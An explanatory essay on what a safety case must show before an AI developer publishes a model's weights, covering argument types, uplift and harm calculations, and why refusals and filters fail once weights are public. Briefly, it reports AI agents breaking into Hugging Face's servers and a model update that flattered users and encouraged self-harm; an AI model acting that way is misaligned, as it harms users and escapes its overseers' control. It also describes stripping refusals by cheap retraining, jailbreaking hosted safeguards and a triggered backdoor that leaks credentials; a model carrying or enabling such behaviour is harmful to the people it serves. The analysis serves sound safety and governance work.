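# Safety cases for releasing open-weight AI models: what an adequate argument must show

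## What a safety case is, and what publishing weights means

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write safety cases for their regulators, and since about 2024 researchers have been working out how to write one for an advanced AI system. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own computers, because the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all released models this way. Nobody can recall a model after its weights are published, which is a reason to ask the developer to show beforehand that the release is safe. It is harder to say what the developer would have to show, in large part because of what weights are and what people can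 do with them.

### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of them. In training, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text, images or other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. The first and largest stage of training is pre-training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files containing the weights, and copying these files costs almost nothing.

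Inference means running the finished model. A user types a question, and the computer uses the weights to calculate an answer without changing them. Inference takes far less hardware than training, so a university lab or a criminal group that could never build a leading model may well be able to run one.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to make the model better at a particular job, such as reading radiological images or writing in a language that the original data barely covered. They also use it to shape behaviour. A model fresh from pre-training will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a nerve agent, so developers fine-tune it on dangerous requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing. This refusal training is the most familiar part of safety fine-tuning. It makes the model usually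 decline to answer, but it does not reliably delete what the model has learned about nerve agents, and somebody who has the weights can fine-tune the model again to undo the refusals. The literature review in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the effect of refusal training as shallow and cheap to reverse.

A commercial chatbot also has protections outside the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model (GPT-5, for example) from the system built around it (ChatGPT). The system can include filters that block harmful questions or harmful answers. These filters are separate software, so a person who downloads a model's weights can run it without them.

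### From hosted service to download

Developers can give outsiders more or less access to a model. The table below follows a scheme from Bengio and colleagues.

| Access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing: the developer keeps the model for itself | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted application | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
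| Hosted API | Send requests to the model from their own programs | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Order a customised version, which stays on the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download, run and retrain the model themselves | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence | Study the training as well, within the licence's limits on use | BLOOM (BigScience) |

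At the far end, some developers publish weights, data and code with no restriction on use at all.

Hosted fine-tuning and an open-weight release both let outsiders retrain a model, but the developer has much more control over hosted fine-tuning. A customer of a hosted service uploads examples and the training runs on machines the developer controls, so the developer can inspect the examples, refuse the job or close the account. Someone who retrains an open-weight model uses their own hardware, without the developer knowing.

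Most downloadable AI models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence to use, change and share it. For an AI model, the equivalent would include the training code and, on many accounts, the training data. Meta's Llama models come with neither, and their licence restricts what users may do. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a definition of open-source AI that requires this fuller kind of openness, from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains standards for open-source licences. Experts still disagree about exactly which components a developer must release. Some models seem to qualify under a looser test. For example, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi as both open-weight and open source.

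The weights matter most for safety because they are all a misuser needs to run and retrain a model. The training data is needed only to rebuild the model from scratch. A licence also does little to stop a misuser. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adapted Meta's models even though the licence forbade it.

### The safety case and its industrial origin

The usual definition of a safety case comes from Defence Standard 00-56, a British defence procurement standard. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, the standard defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe "for a given application ...".

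A safety case has to specify the system's operating environment, because nobody can show that a system is safe in general. A lorry that is safe on a motorway may be lethal in a playground. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines the operating environment of an AI system to include who can reach it and how, so a hosted model and a downloadable copy of it need different safety cases. The developer also has to explain why its test results and the good practices it followed, taken together, mean that the risk is acceptable. The paper stresses that test results or a checklist of practices alone are not a safety case.

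*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the safety case to industrial disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt safety cases, in 1965.

The change was clearest offshore. Before Piper Alpha, inspectors enforced one rigid set of regulations on every installation in the British North Sea, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). An operator that complied had done its job, even if the rules didn't cover the hazards on its own platform. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry into the disaster, made one central recommendation, that every operator or owner write a safety case and submit it to the regulator for acceptance.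 The government accepted all his recommendations, according to Hansard (1996). Under the new rules, each operator had to show the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), that its safety management was adequate and that it would cut the risk to workers from major accidents to the lowest level "reasonably practicable". Once a transitional period ended on 30 November 1995, it was illegal to run a platform without an accepted safety case. This remained an offence under the regulations that later replaced those rules, according to HSE's guide to the later regulations.

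Under the old system, an inspector had to find a broken rule before anyone could object. Under the new one, the operator has to persuade the regulator before the platform can operate. Buhl and colleagues found the same arrangement in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail. They also admit that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work; most practitioners believe in them, but some critics say they give false assurance.

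### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers once wrote safety cases as ordinary prose, which could be hard for reviewers to follow. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) connects the move to structured notations with the poor safety documents behind accidents such as Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash. Two common notations, Goal Structuring Notation and Claims Arguments Evidence, lay out the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims under it and evidence at the bottom.

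For example, the main claim about a footbridge in a public park might be that it is safe for up to 200 people at a time. The owner splits this into smaller claims: the deck will carry the weight, the railings will stop people falling off, and rust will not weaken the steel between yearly inspections. These support the main claim only if they cover every way the bridge could hurt somebody, so the owner must also argue that nothing is missing, perhaps with a survey of past footbridge accidents.

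Two hundred people at 80 kilograms each weigh 16 tonnes. Instead of using a crowd, the owner tests the bridge with 24 tonnes of water tanks, 50% more than the claim requires, and engineers measure how far the deck bends and whether it springs back. Their measurements are the evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects the measurements to the claim: a deck that holds 24 tonnes of water will hold 16 tonnes of people.

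A reviewer then points out that a crowd walking in step can set a bridge swinging at a load it would hold without trouble if everyone stood still. This objection is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. The engineers measured correctly, but the argument doesn't account for walking. The owner can run a vibration test, stiffen the deck, or narrow the claim to a smaller crowd.

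*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) names the two moves that the bridge owner made. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Substitution replaces a claim that is hard to test with one that is easier to test, as the owner did by using water instead of people. AI developers need substitution constantly because they won't have someone build a biological weapon to test whether a model can help. They test a less dangerous task and argue that the result also applies to the dangerous one.

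### Four kinds of argument for AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed account of how such arguments might work for advanced AI, and sorted them into four kinds. An inability argument is that the AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if someone tried to make it do so. A control argument is that the system might be able to cause one in other circumstances, but measures such as monitoring or restricted internet access prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause serious harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend. A deference argument is that other AI systems, at least as credible as human experts, judge the system to be safe.

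Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as models become more capable. For the inability argument, the oldest and simplest of the AI safety arguments, a red team (a group of testers who play the attacker) looks for ways to cause harm with a model that is free of all restrictions. Clymer and colleagues give an open-sourced model as an example.

Buhl and colleagues focus less on kinds of argument than on what the finished document must contain: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. Their example is a hosted model. They treat the risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the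 software built around the model, plus a certain amount of extra training. If improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new safety case.

Clymer and colleagues also give a figure, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the deployment period. If that period is a year, their figure is ten thousand times more permissive than Buhl and colleagues' one in ten million. Both papers present their numbers only as examples, but the gap shows that there is still no settled meaning of "safe enough". It is also hard to see how any test on a language model could establish a probability of one in ten million. In practice, Buhl and colleagues' illustration uses capability thresholds instead. Experts agree on what a model would have to be able to do before it became dangerous, and evaluations check that it can't do it. Many developers already publish such thresholds in their safety policies.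 A safety case must also explain why a model below the threshold is safe enough to release.

Researchers have since added to the method. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worked with outside groups on draft safety cases, starting with the risk of cyberattacks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence in this literature into types, including test results, expert judgement, formal proofs and studies of a model's inner workings.

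### The safety case as a prerequisite

Requiring a safety case before publishing weights puts the burden of proof on the developer. Buhl and colleagues state the starting assumption that a system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe. The developer writes the argument, someone else reviews it, and the weights stay unpublished until a person or body with the authority to refuse, such as a company's board or a regulator, has accepted it. An inconclusive test therefore counts against release, whereas it would have no effect if the system were presumed safe.

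The opposite assumption, that whoever wants a restriction must prove the danger, has had plenty of support. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises a 2024 report in which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build up its capacity to monitor them. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. In a recent case, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on closed models had blocked the work. Open weights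 also let hospitals and firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let people with little money adapt a model to a language that commercial developers neglect. A rule that presumes danger will cause some models to be wrongly withheld, and people will lose these benefits.

Proof should come before release mainly because the usual remedy for a bad decision isn't available afterwards. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking a safety case after deployment and revoke approval if new evidence undermines it. Revoking approval would shut down an oil platform, but for a model that thousands of people have already copied, it would do little more than stop further official downloads. Özcan and colleagues accordingly propose that developers release a model openly only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks.

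Requiring a safety case for every open-weight model would make no sense. Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, and Özcan and colleagues found that even among the ten most downloaded, some are about 400 times larger than others. Most of the models on the site are too weak to help anyone do serious damage. Safety cases are expensive to write and review, and Buhl and colleagues recommend them only for the highest-risk systems. For open weights, that means the few releases each year that come near the most capable closed models.

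## How the argument for a hosted model changes once the weights are public

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary AI assistant that outsiders can reach only through the developer's service. The case is mostly a control argument, which relies on the developer's measures to prevent harm and is one of the four kinds of AI safety argument described in a 2024 paper also led by Joshua Clymer. Nearly every claim in the case depends on something the developer controls, so going through the claims one at a time is a good way to find out how much of the argument a developer loses by publishing the weights.

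### The case for a hosted assistant

The developer's own tests have found that, without safeguards, the imaginary assistant would give real help to somebody trying to cause large-scale harm, so the developer can't make an inability argument. Instead, the developer claims that with safeguards the assistant adds no more than a threshold amount of expected harm, T, which could be a number of deaths per year or a sum of money. Clymer and colleagues leave T for the developer to set from its own safety policy.

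The misuser in this case is a novice working alone, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The safeguards include refusal training and separate filters that check each question and answer. The developer also verifies users' identities, bans accounts that keep asking suspicious questions and reports the worst offenders to the police. It pays people who report jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer a request it should refuse, and updates the model and filters every 24 hours to block new ones.

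To test these safeguards, the developer hires a red team. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests, the testers try to get them answered, and the developer records how long each tester spends per answer. Each answer scores between 0 (useless) and 1 (as good as the unrestricted model would give). The developer pays large sums for success and hires testers who own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might want the model to pass. The developer tests bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time for the requests. In the main test, when a tester would have lost an account, the developer instead adds extra time to that tester's record. A second team measures how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks.

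An "uplift model" then converts time into harm. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how long novices keep trying before they stop, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The developer calculates R for a world with the safeguarded assistant and for a world without it. The difference is the uplift, which has to stay below T.

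Safeguards enter the calculation by slowing the novice down. Suppose a novice with an unrestricted model would put Q requests a day to it, and that getting round the safeguards for r requests takes extra time E(r). Then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)

A user facing safeguards gets the same answers as an unrestricted user, but later. In an invented example, a novice wants five answers a day but has to spend two extra days on each one. After 60 days the novice has about 27 answers, which an unrestricted user would have had in five and a half days. Most people would probably have given up before the 60 days were over.

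The red team keeps working after launch and may even buy jailbreaks on the black market, as a criminal would. If its results suggest that the risk will rise above T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose a month arbitrarily, but checked it with a simulation in which a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard suddenly appears. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass T, because even an unrestricted novice needs a long time to do serious damage. They call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that this kind of case is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

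### What the developer gives up

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones:

- More people can get the model.
- Users can customise it much more.
- Users can run and adapt it on their own hardware.
- The developer can't take access back.
- The developer can't monitor or moderate what people do with it.

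Broader access, easier customization and the ability to adapt and run the model locally account for most of the benefits of open weights. But the developer can no longer withdraw access or monitor and moderate use, which removes much of the hosted safety case. Limiting downloads to approved users doesn't reliably solve this problem. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's release of its first LLaMA model in March 2023 as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce.

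Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases to show why it matters that a developer can't recall a model once its weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If gpt-oss-120b had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it couldn't have replaced the copies people already had.

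Stopping official downloads can still slow the spread of a model, and a safer replacement can make the old one obsolete sooner, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Most ordinary users will probably switch to a better model when one appears, but someone who wants the old model because it is dangerous has no reason to switch.

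The table below compares the main claims in the hosted case with what a developer could still claim after publishing the weights.

| Claim | Evidence for a hosted model | Status after release | What must replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant adds no more than T of expected harm | Red-team results and the uplift model | The limit can stay, but the calculation can't count on safeguards the user can remove | An estimate of the harm from the model without those safeguards, with a larger safety margin |
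| The only serious added risk is that novices misuse it in one particular way | Experts' reading of capability tests | Remains, but must cover every modified version and more skilled misusers | Capability tests on modified versions, and a wider study of threat actors |
| The test requests represent what misusers would ask | Expert judgement | Remains in part | Tasks that also cover what retraining and added tools make possible |
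| Getting round the safeguards takes a lot of time | Paid red team and a separate test of bans | Filters and bans go; refusals count for almost nothing | Evidence that the capability is absent, or that safeguards in the weights survive retraining |
| The testers are better than the misusers | Hiring, pay and equal resources | Fails if the comparison is only with novices | Testers who can match a skilled group that modifies the model and shares the result |
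| The model behaves in use as it did in the test | Little difference between test and use | Fails for modified versions | Tests on a range of modified versions |
| The developer will notice rising risk and correct it within a month | Continuous testing, daily patches and the power to restrict access | Patching and withdrawal no longer reach existing copies; most monitoring goes | A forecast, made before release, of the risk over the model's whole useful life |
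| The safeguards will stay in place | The developer's policies, and the lack of outsiders able to remove them | False from the day of release | Nothing: the developer must assume that someone will remove them |

The uplift calculation changes the most. Once the weights are public, one person can remove the refusals and share the result. For everyone else, the extra time E(r) shrinks to the time it takes to find and download that copy, regardless of how many questions they ask. The novice who had 27 answers after 60 days would now have nearly 300. The uplift is then whatever the unrestricted model adds, which the developer accepted at the start was too much. The imaginary assistant therefore can't pass as an open-weight release, however good its filters are.

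The one-month response fails for a similar reason. In the simulation's worst case, all the safeguards stopped working overnight, which is roughly what happens when an open-weight model is released. The risk might still take months to pass T, but the developer could do little in response to the warning.

The last claim in the table depends on evidence from Clymer and colleagues, who write that no outsider seems likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. That is reasonable for a hosted model, because an outsider would have to break into the developer's servers to remove them. Anyone who downloads a model's weights already has everything they need to do so.

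### A stricter threshold and a wider set of misusers

T itself doesn't have to change, since a death is equally bad whether the model behind it was hosted or downloaded. But developers often use capability thresholds instead of estimates of harm, and these thresholds do have to change. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because developers setting a threshold for hosted models can assume that filters and access controls will remove some of the risk. They add that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open weights, because nobody knows how long the safeguards will last. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models,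 so one of its two sponsors is proposing a stricter standard for its own products. It is less clear how much lower the threshold should be. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement about the model, its likely users and society's defences, which would be hard for a reviewer to check.

The developer also has to consider more kinds of people. Tse and colleagues describe four groups: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single powerful computer, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. A published model reaches all of them at once. They can also help each other. For example, a professional team can remove the safeguards and republish the model for ordinary users. The testers therefore have to be at least as skilled as the people whose modified version a novice will download.

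Hardware limits this somewhat. The largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from them to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. A safety case could use the hardware requirements as evidence about how many people could misuse a model. This evidence wouldn't help much for smaller models or against people who can rent the computers.

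Publishing the weights removes most of the control measures, so the developer has to rely more on an inability argument. When a hosted model becomes too capable for that argument, its developer can switch to a control argument, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes. A developer that wants to publish weights mostly can't make that switch, unless it has safeguards that survive retraining or can show that society's defences are good enough.

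Releasing a model's weights makes capability tests much more important, but these tests are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If a hosted model passes a test it should have failed, the developer can still rely on filters, monitoring and bans.

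### Why refusals carry almost no weight

Refusal training usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, and anyone with a copy can train the refusals away. An attacker can work on a private copy for as long as they like without the developer noticing, and once one attacker succeeds, they can share the result with everyone.

People often remove the safeguards from open-weight models. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, Hugging Face recently hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised their models as uncensored or without safeguards. The British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests an attack planner might make, and scored them out of 100 for how consistently they refused. Open-weight and closed models scored similarly when their safeguards were intact. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored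 97, but a version with its refusals removed scored about 3. Every model modified this way failed the test.

Removing refusals isn't expensive. The literature review in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes how researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining can undo the safeguards in any model, so developers can at best make this very laborious. Some developers accept that they can't rely on refusals. Thinking Machines, which published the open-weight model Inkling, writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusal behaviour "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard".

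A low refusal score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Tech Against Terrorism measured whether models provide what users ask for, not whether anyone could act on it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, it found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. A small model that answers every question about nerve agents may get most of the answers wrong. The safety case therefore depends on how much useful help a model can give once its refusals are removed.

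Refusals and filters remain useful against accidents. The UK AI Security Institute expects filters that a developer supplies with the weights to protect against accidental harm and unsophisticated misusers, and to give other companies a safeguard they can build into their products. A developer can cite refusals and filters in a safety case for those purposes, but not as evidence that a determined person won't get a harmful answer.

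### Why tests of the released file don't transfer

A derivative is a model that somebody makes by changing a published one, for example by retraining it, merging it with another model, compressing it to run on cheaper hardware or connecting it to tools. Hugging Face and similar sites host millions of models, and according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a substantial share are derivatives of relatively few originals. The developer tested the original, but usually nobody has to test the derivatives before people use them, and nobody tells the developer they exist.

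If a model still refuses dangerous requests, testing it mostly measures how often it refuses. When it refuses all 100 questions in a test, the tester learns almost nothing about whether it could have answered them. A modified version that doesn't refuse may answer them all. Someone could also train that version on specialist data or let it search a database, which would give it abilities the original never had.

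Derivatives can also become less safe by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals. A company that adapts a model to answer customers' questions could weaken its refusals without realising it. Microsoft and Nvidia similarly warn, in a joint paper described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without making it worse at its normal tasks.

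The hosted case excludes sabotage of the training data on the grounds that nobody who might attempt it would want to help novices make pathogens. That reasoning doesn't cover strangers who republish altered models for other purposes, such as theft. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, in an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the researchers ran the model in a coding tool and the trigger appeared, the model handed over the project's login credentials.

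Honest users can partly protect themselves by checking a cryptographic signature, as Microsoft and Nvidia recommend, to confirm that a downloaded file is the one the developer published. If it is, the developer's tests apply to it, at least until the user changes it. Someone who wants an altered version for misuse will ignore the signature.

Bad actors will run a different version of an open-weight model from the one the government tested. Tech Policy Press describes a common argument that this makes safety controls pointless, but it is instead a reason for testers to modify the model themselves and see what people could turn it into. The UK AI Security Institute recommends giving auditors full access to the weights for this purpose, because they can't assess the effects of modification just by prompting the model.

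Nobody can test every derivative, so the developer would need to find something close to the worst one and show that even that one is safe enough. There is still no rigorous way to do this. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it remains unclear how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

### Hosted models can fail too

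Hosting alone doesn't make a model safe. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the company's own hosted service in at least 98% of attempts, although they note that a developer can't patch copies of a model once its weights are published. Customers can sometimes also remove refusals through hosted fine-tuning. Anyone who steals a hosted model's weights can do everything that someone who downloads open weights can do, so the safety case for a hosted model also has to show that the developer's computer security is good enough.

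Refusals in hosted and open-weight models differ in degree. Both kinds of model can be made to answer, but the developer of a hosted model can slow down the people trying and catch some of them. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News, the company banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this partly because the model ran on a system it controlled.

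Some use of open-weight models can still be monitored. Many people run the models through a hosting company, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with these companies to monitor or moderate use. Tse and colleagues see hosting and download sites as the main places where anyone could still check users' identities or watch for misuse. But a safety case can't rely on this to stop a serious attacker, who can run the model privately.

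Releasing the weights greatly weakens any safety argument that relies on patching or withdrawing the model. A developer that discovers a jailbreak in its hosted model can update the model for every user, including attackers. Once the weights are public, attackers can keep using the old version.

### What outsiders can find out

Publishing the weights also allows outside researchers to gather evidence that they usually can't get from a hosted service. They can examine the model's internals, modify it and test it with the same tools an attacker would use. On a hosted service, filters may block the tests, and the company may retire the model before anyone can repeat an experiment. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers need continued access to the same model to make their results reproducible.

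Public weights have already helped people learn more about safety. Thinking Machines credits research on open weights with showing that refusal training is shallow. Casper and colleagues write that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about its own model, including claims the developer would prefer they didn't check.

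Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers often need the training data as well as the weights, for example to work out where a bias came from or whether a model had already seen the questions in a test. Publishing the weights also doesn't guarantee that anyone with the right skills will examine them.

The bigger problem for a safety case is that outsiders may find a serious fault only after release. The developer can fix it in the next model, but people will already have copies of the released one. A developer that wants to use outside scrutiny as evidence for a release therefore has to give some researchers the full weights beforehand.

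## The claim to be proved: no significant novel harm

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights might claim that neither the model nor anything people can turn it into can cause significant novel harm. Tse and colleagues come close to this wording when they reserve full open-weight release for a "green zone", where the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the original model and for versions that somebody has stripped of refusals or retrained for misuse. A reviewer could not test either statement as worded, and would first have to ask what the harm is novel compared with, how much of it counts as significant, and who is supposed to be unable to cause it.

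### What the words have to mean

Harm from a release is novel if it wouldn't have happened otherwise, even if similar harm has happened before. Phishing is decades old, but if a release leads to a thousand extra successful phishing attacks, the damage from them is novel. A recipe for a new poison that nobody ever uses causes no novel harm. Identifying novel harm therefore means comparing a world where the developer publishes the weights with one where it doesn't. People in both worlds have the same older models, search engines and textbooks, although experts disagree about which of these to count.

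The comparison can also show that a release reduces risk. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes marginal risk as the extent to which a release would "increase or decrease a given risk". If defenders use the model to fix software faster than attackers use it to break in, the marginal risk is negative. A developer must therefore say whether it is claiming that the harm is small, or that the harm minus the protection is small. The second claim needs evidence about defenders as well as attackers, and that evidence is scarce. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets the benefit to defenders at zero in its estimate of the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and describes a matching estimate for defence as necessary work.

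"Significant" needs a threshold. It can be a capability threshold, which developers often use, or what *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm a company will accept. Companies word their thresholds differently, as Anterola and colleagues show for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", which doesn't give a number. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if, for example, it can automate an attack on a reasonably well-defended target from start to finish. The same model could reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's.

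A safety case that sets a numerical threshold for harm has to specify whether the threshold limits the yearly total, the worst single event or both. Anterola and colleagues take their $1 billion reference point from a Californian law that applies it to a single incident, but they compare it with their estimate of total harm over a year. They warn that the two measures are different. Nearly three-quarters of their estimated total comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where no single incident would come close to $1 billion.

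Rare catastrophes show why it may need both. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that open-weight models at the level of capability it discusses would raise the chance of a pandemic like COVID by somewhat more than 0.1% per year. It puts COVID's death toll at around 30 million, which implies 30,000 or more expected deaths a year. The estimate is one person's judgement, and a commenter thought it too low. An average of 30,000 deaths a year describes this danger badly, because in most years nobody would die. A limit on the chance of a pandemic would be easier to understand.

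Nobody can prove that a model "cannot cause" significant novel harm if "cannot" means that the harm is impossible. A government with enough money and time could do almost anything with almost any model, including build a better one from it. The developer can only claim that particular kinds of people, with stated skills, equipment and money, won't manage to cause such harm within a stated time.

The claim depends on two periods of time. The first is how long an attacker spends on a project. In their safety case for a hosted assistant, Clymer and colleagues count only novices who spend more than two weeks on an attempt, so their argument does not cover harm that takes an afternoon. The second is how long after release the claim must hold. For an open-weight model, that is as long as people are likely to find it useful.

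For a hypothetical model, a claim about cyberattacks that a reviewer could try to disprove might read: "For five years after release, the model will add less than $100 million a year to the expected damage from cyberattacks by criminal groups with up to 30 people, $1 million and six months to prepare. This includes damage done with anything that they or others build from the weights."

### Calculating the added harm

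Anterola and colleagues estimate harm separately for each pathway, meaning a particular way for a particular kind of attacker to cause a particular kind of damage. They multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage from a success. Then they subtract what the same calculation gives without AI, and add up the pathways. The simplest version, with one pathway for each group of attackers g, is

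added harm per year = Σ A<sub>g</sub> × (p<sub>g,with</sub> − p<sub>g,without</sub>) × D<sub>g</sub>

where A is the number of attempts per year, p is the chance of success with or without the new model, and D is the damage per success. Clymer and colleagues' uplift calculation works the same way, except that their chance of success depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. Here p is an average over all attempts.

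Suppose criminal groups make 200 serious attempts a year to shut down large companies' computer systems. Without the new model 1% of attempts succeed, and with it 1.5% do. Each success costs $50 million. The groups would have succeeded twice a year and now succeed three times, so the release adds $50 million a year. The result changes with the inputs:

| What is different | Calculation | Added harm per year |
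|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original example) | 200 × 0.5% × $50m | $50m |
| There are 400 attempts a year, with or without the release | 400 × 0.5% × $50m | $100m |
| The model raises success to 2% | 200 × 1% × $50m | $100m |
| Each success costs $25m | 200 × 0.5% × $25m | $25m |
| The model also attracts 100 more attempts | (300 × 1.5% − 200 × 1%) × $50m | $125m |
| The model also raises the damage per success to $60m | 3 × $60m − 2 × $50m | $80m |

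The simple formula can't produce the last two rows, because it assumes that the release changes only the chance of success. The fuller version compares all three inputs with and without the model:

added harm per year = Σ (A<sub>g,with</sub> × p<sub>g,with</sub> × D<sub>g,with</sub> − A<sub>g,without</sub> × p<sub>g,without</sub> × D<sub>g,without</sub>)

Clymer and colleagues keep the number of attempts fixed, which leaves out anyone who tries only because the model makes it look feasible. Some evidence suggests that this omission matters. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts, and experts simulated by language models, to estimate how AI changes nine kinds of cyberattack. The number of attackers and the attempts each one makes were two of four inputs, and none of the four accounted for most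 of the added risk across the nine kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but their results are a good reason not to assume that only the chance of success will change.

How much harm a percentage improvement adds depends on the attackers' starting success rate. In the example, the model makes attackers 50% more successful. If their success rate had started at 10% instead of 1%, the same improvement would raise it to 15%, and the added harm would be $500 million a year.

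The low starting point also makes the change hard to measure, because detecting it would take more realistic attacks on large companies than anyone is going to run. Telling a 1.5% success rate from 1% by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power) would take about 7,700 attempts with the model and another 7,700 without it.

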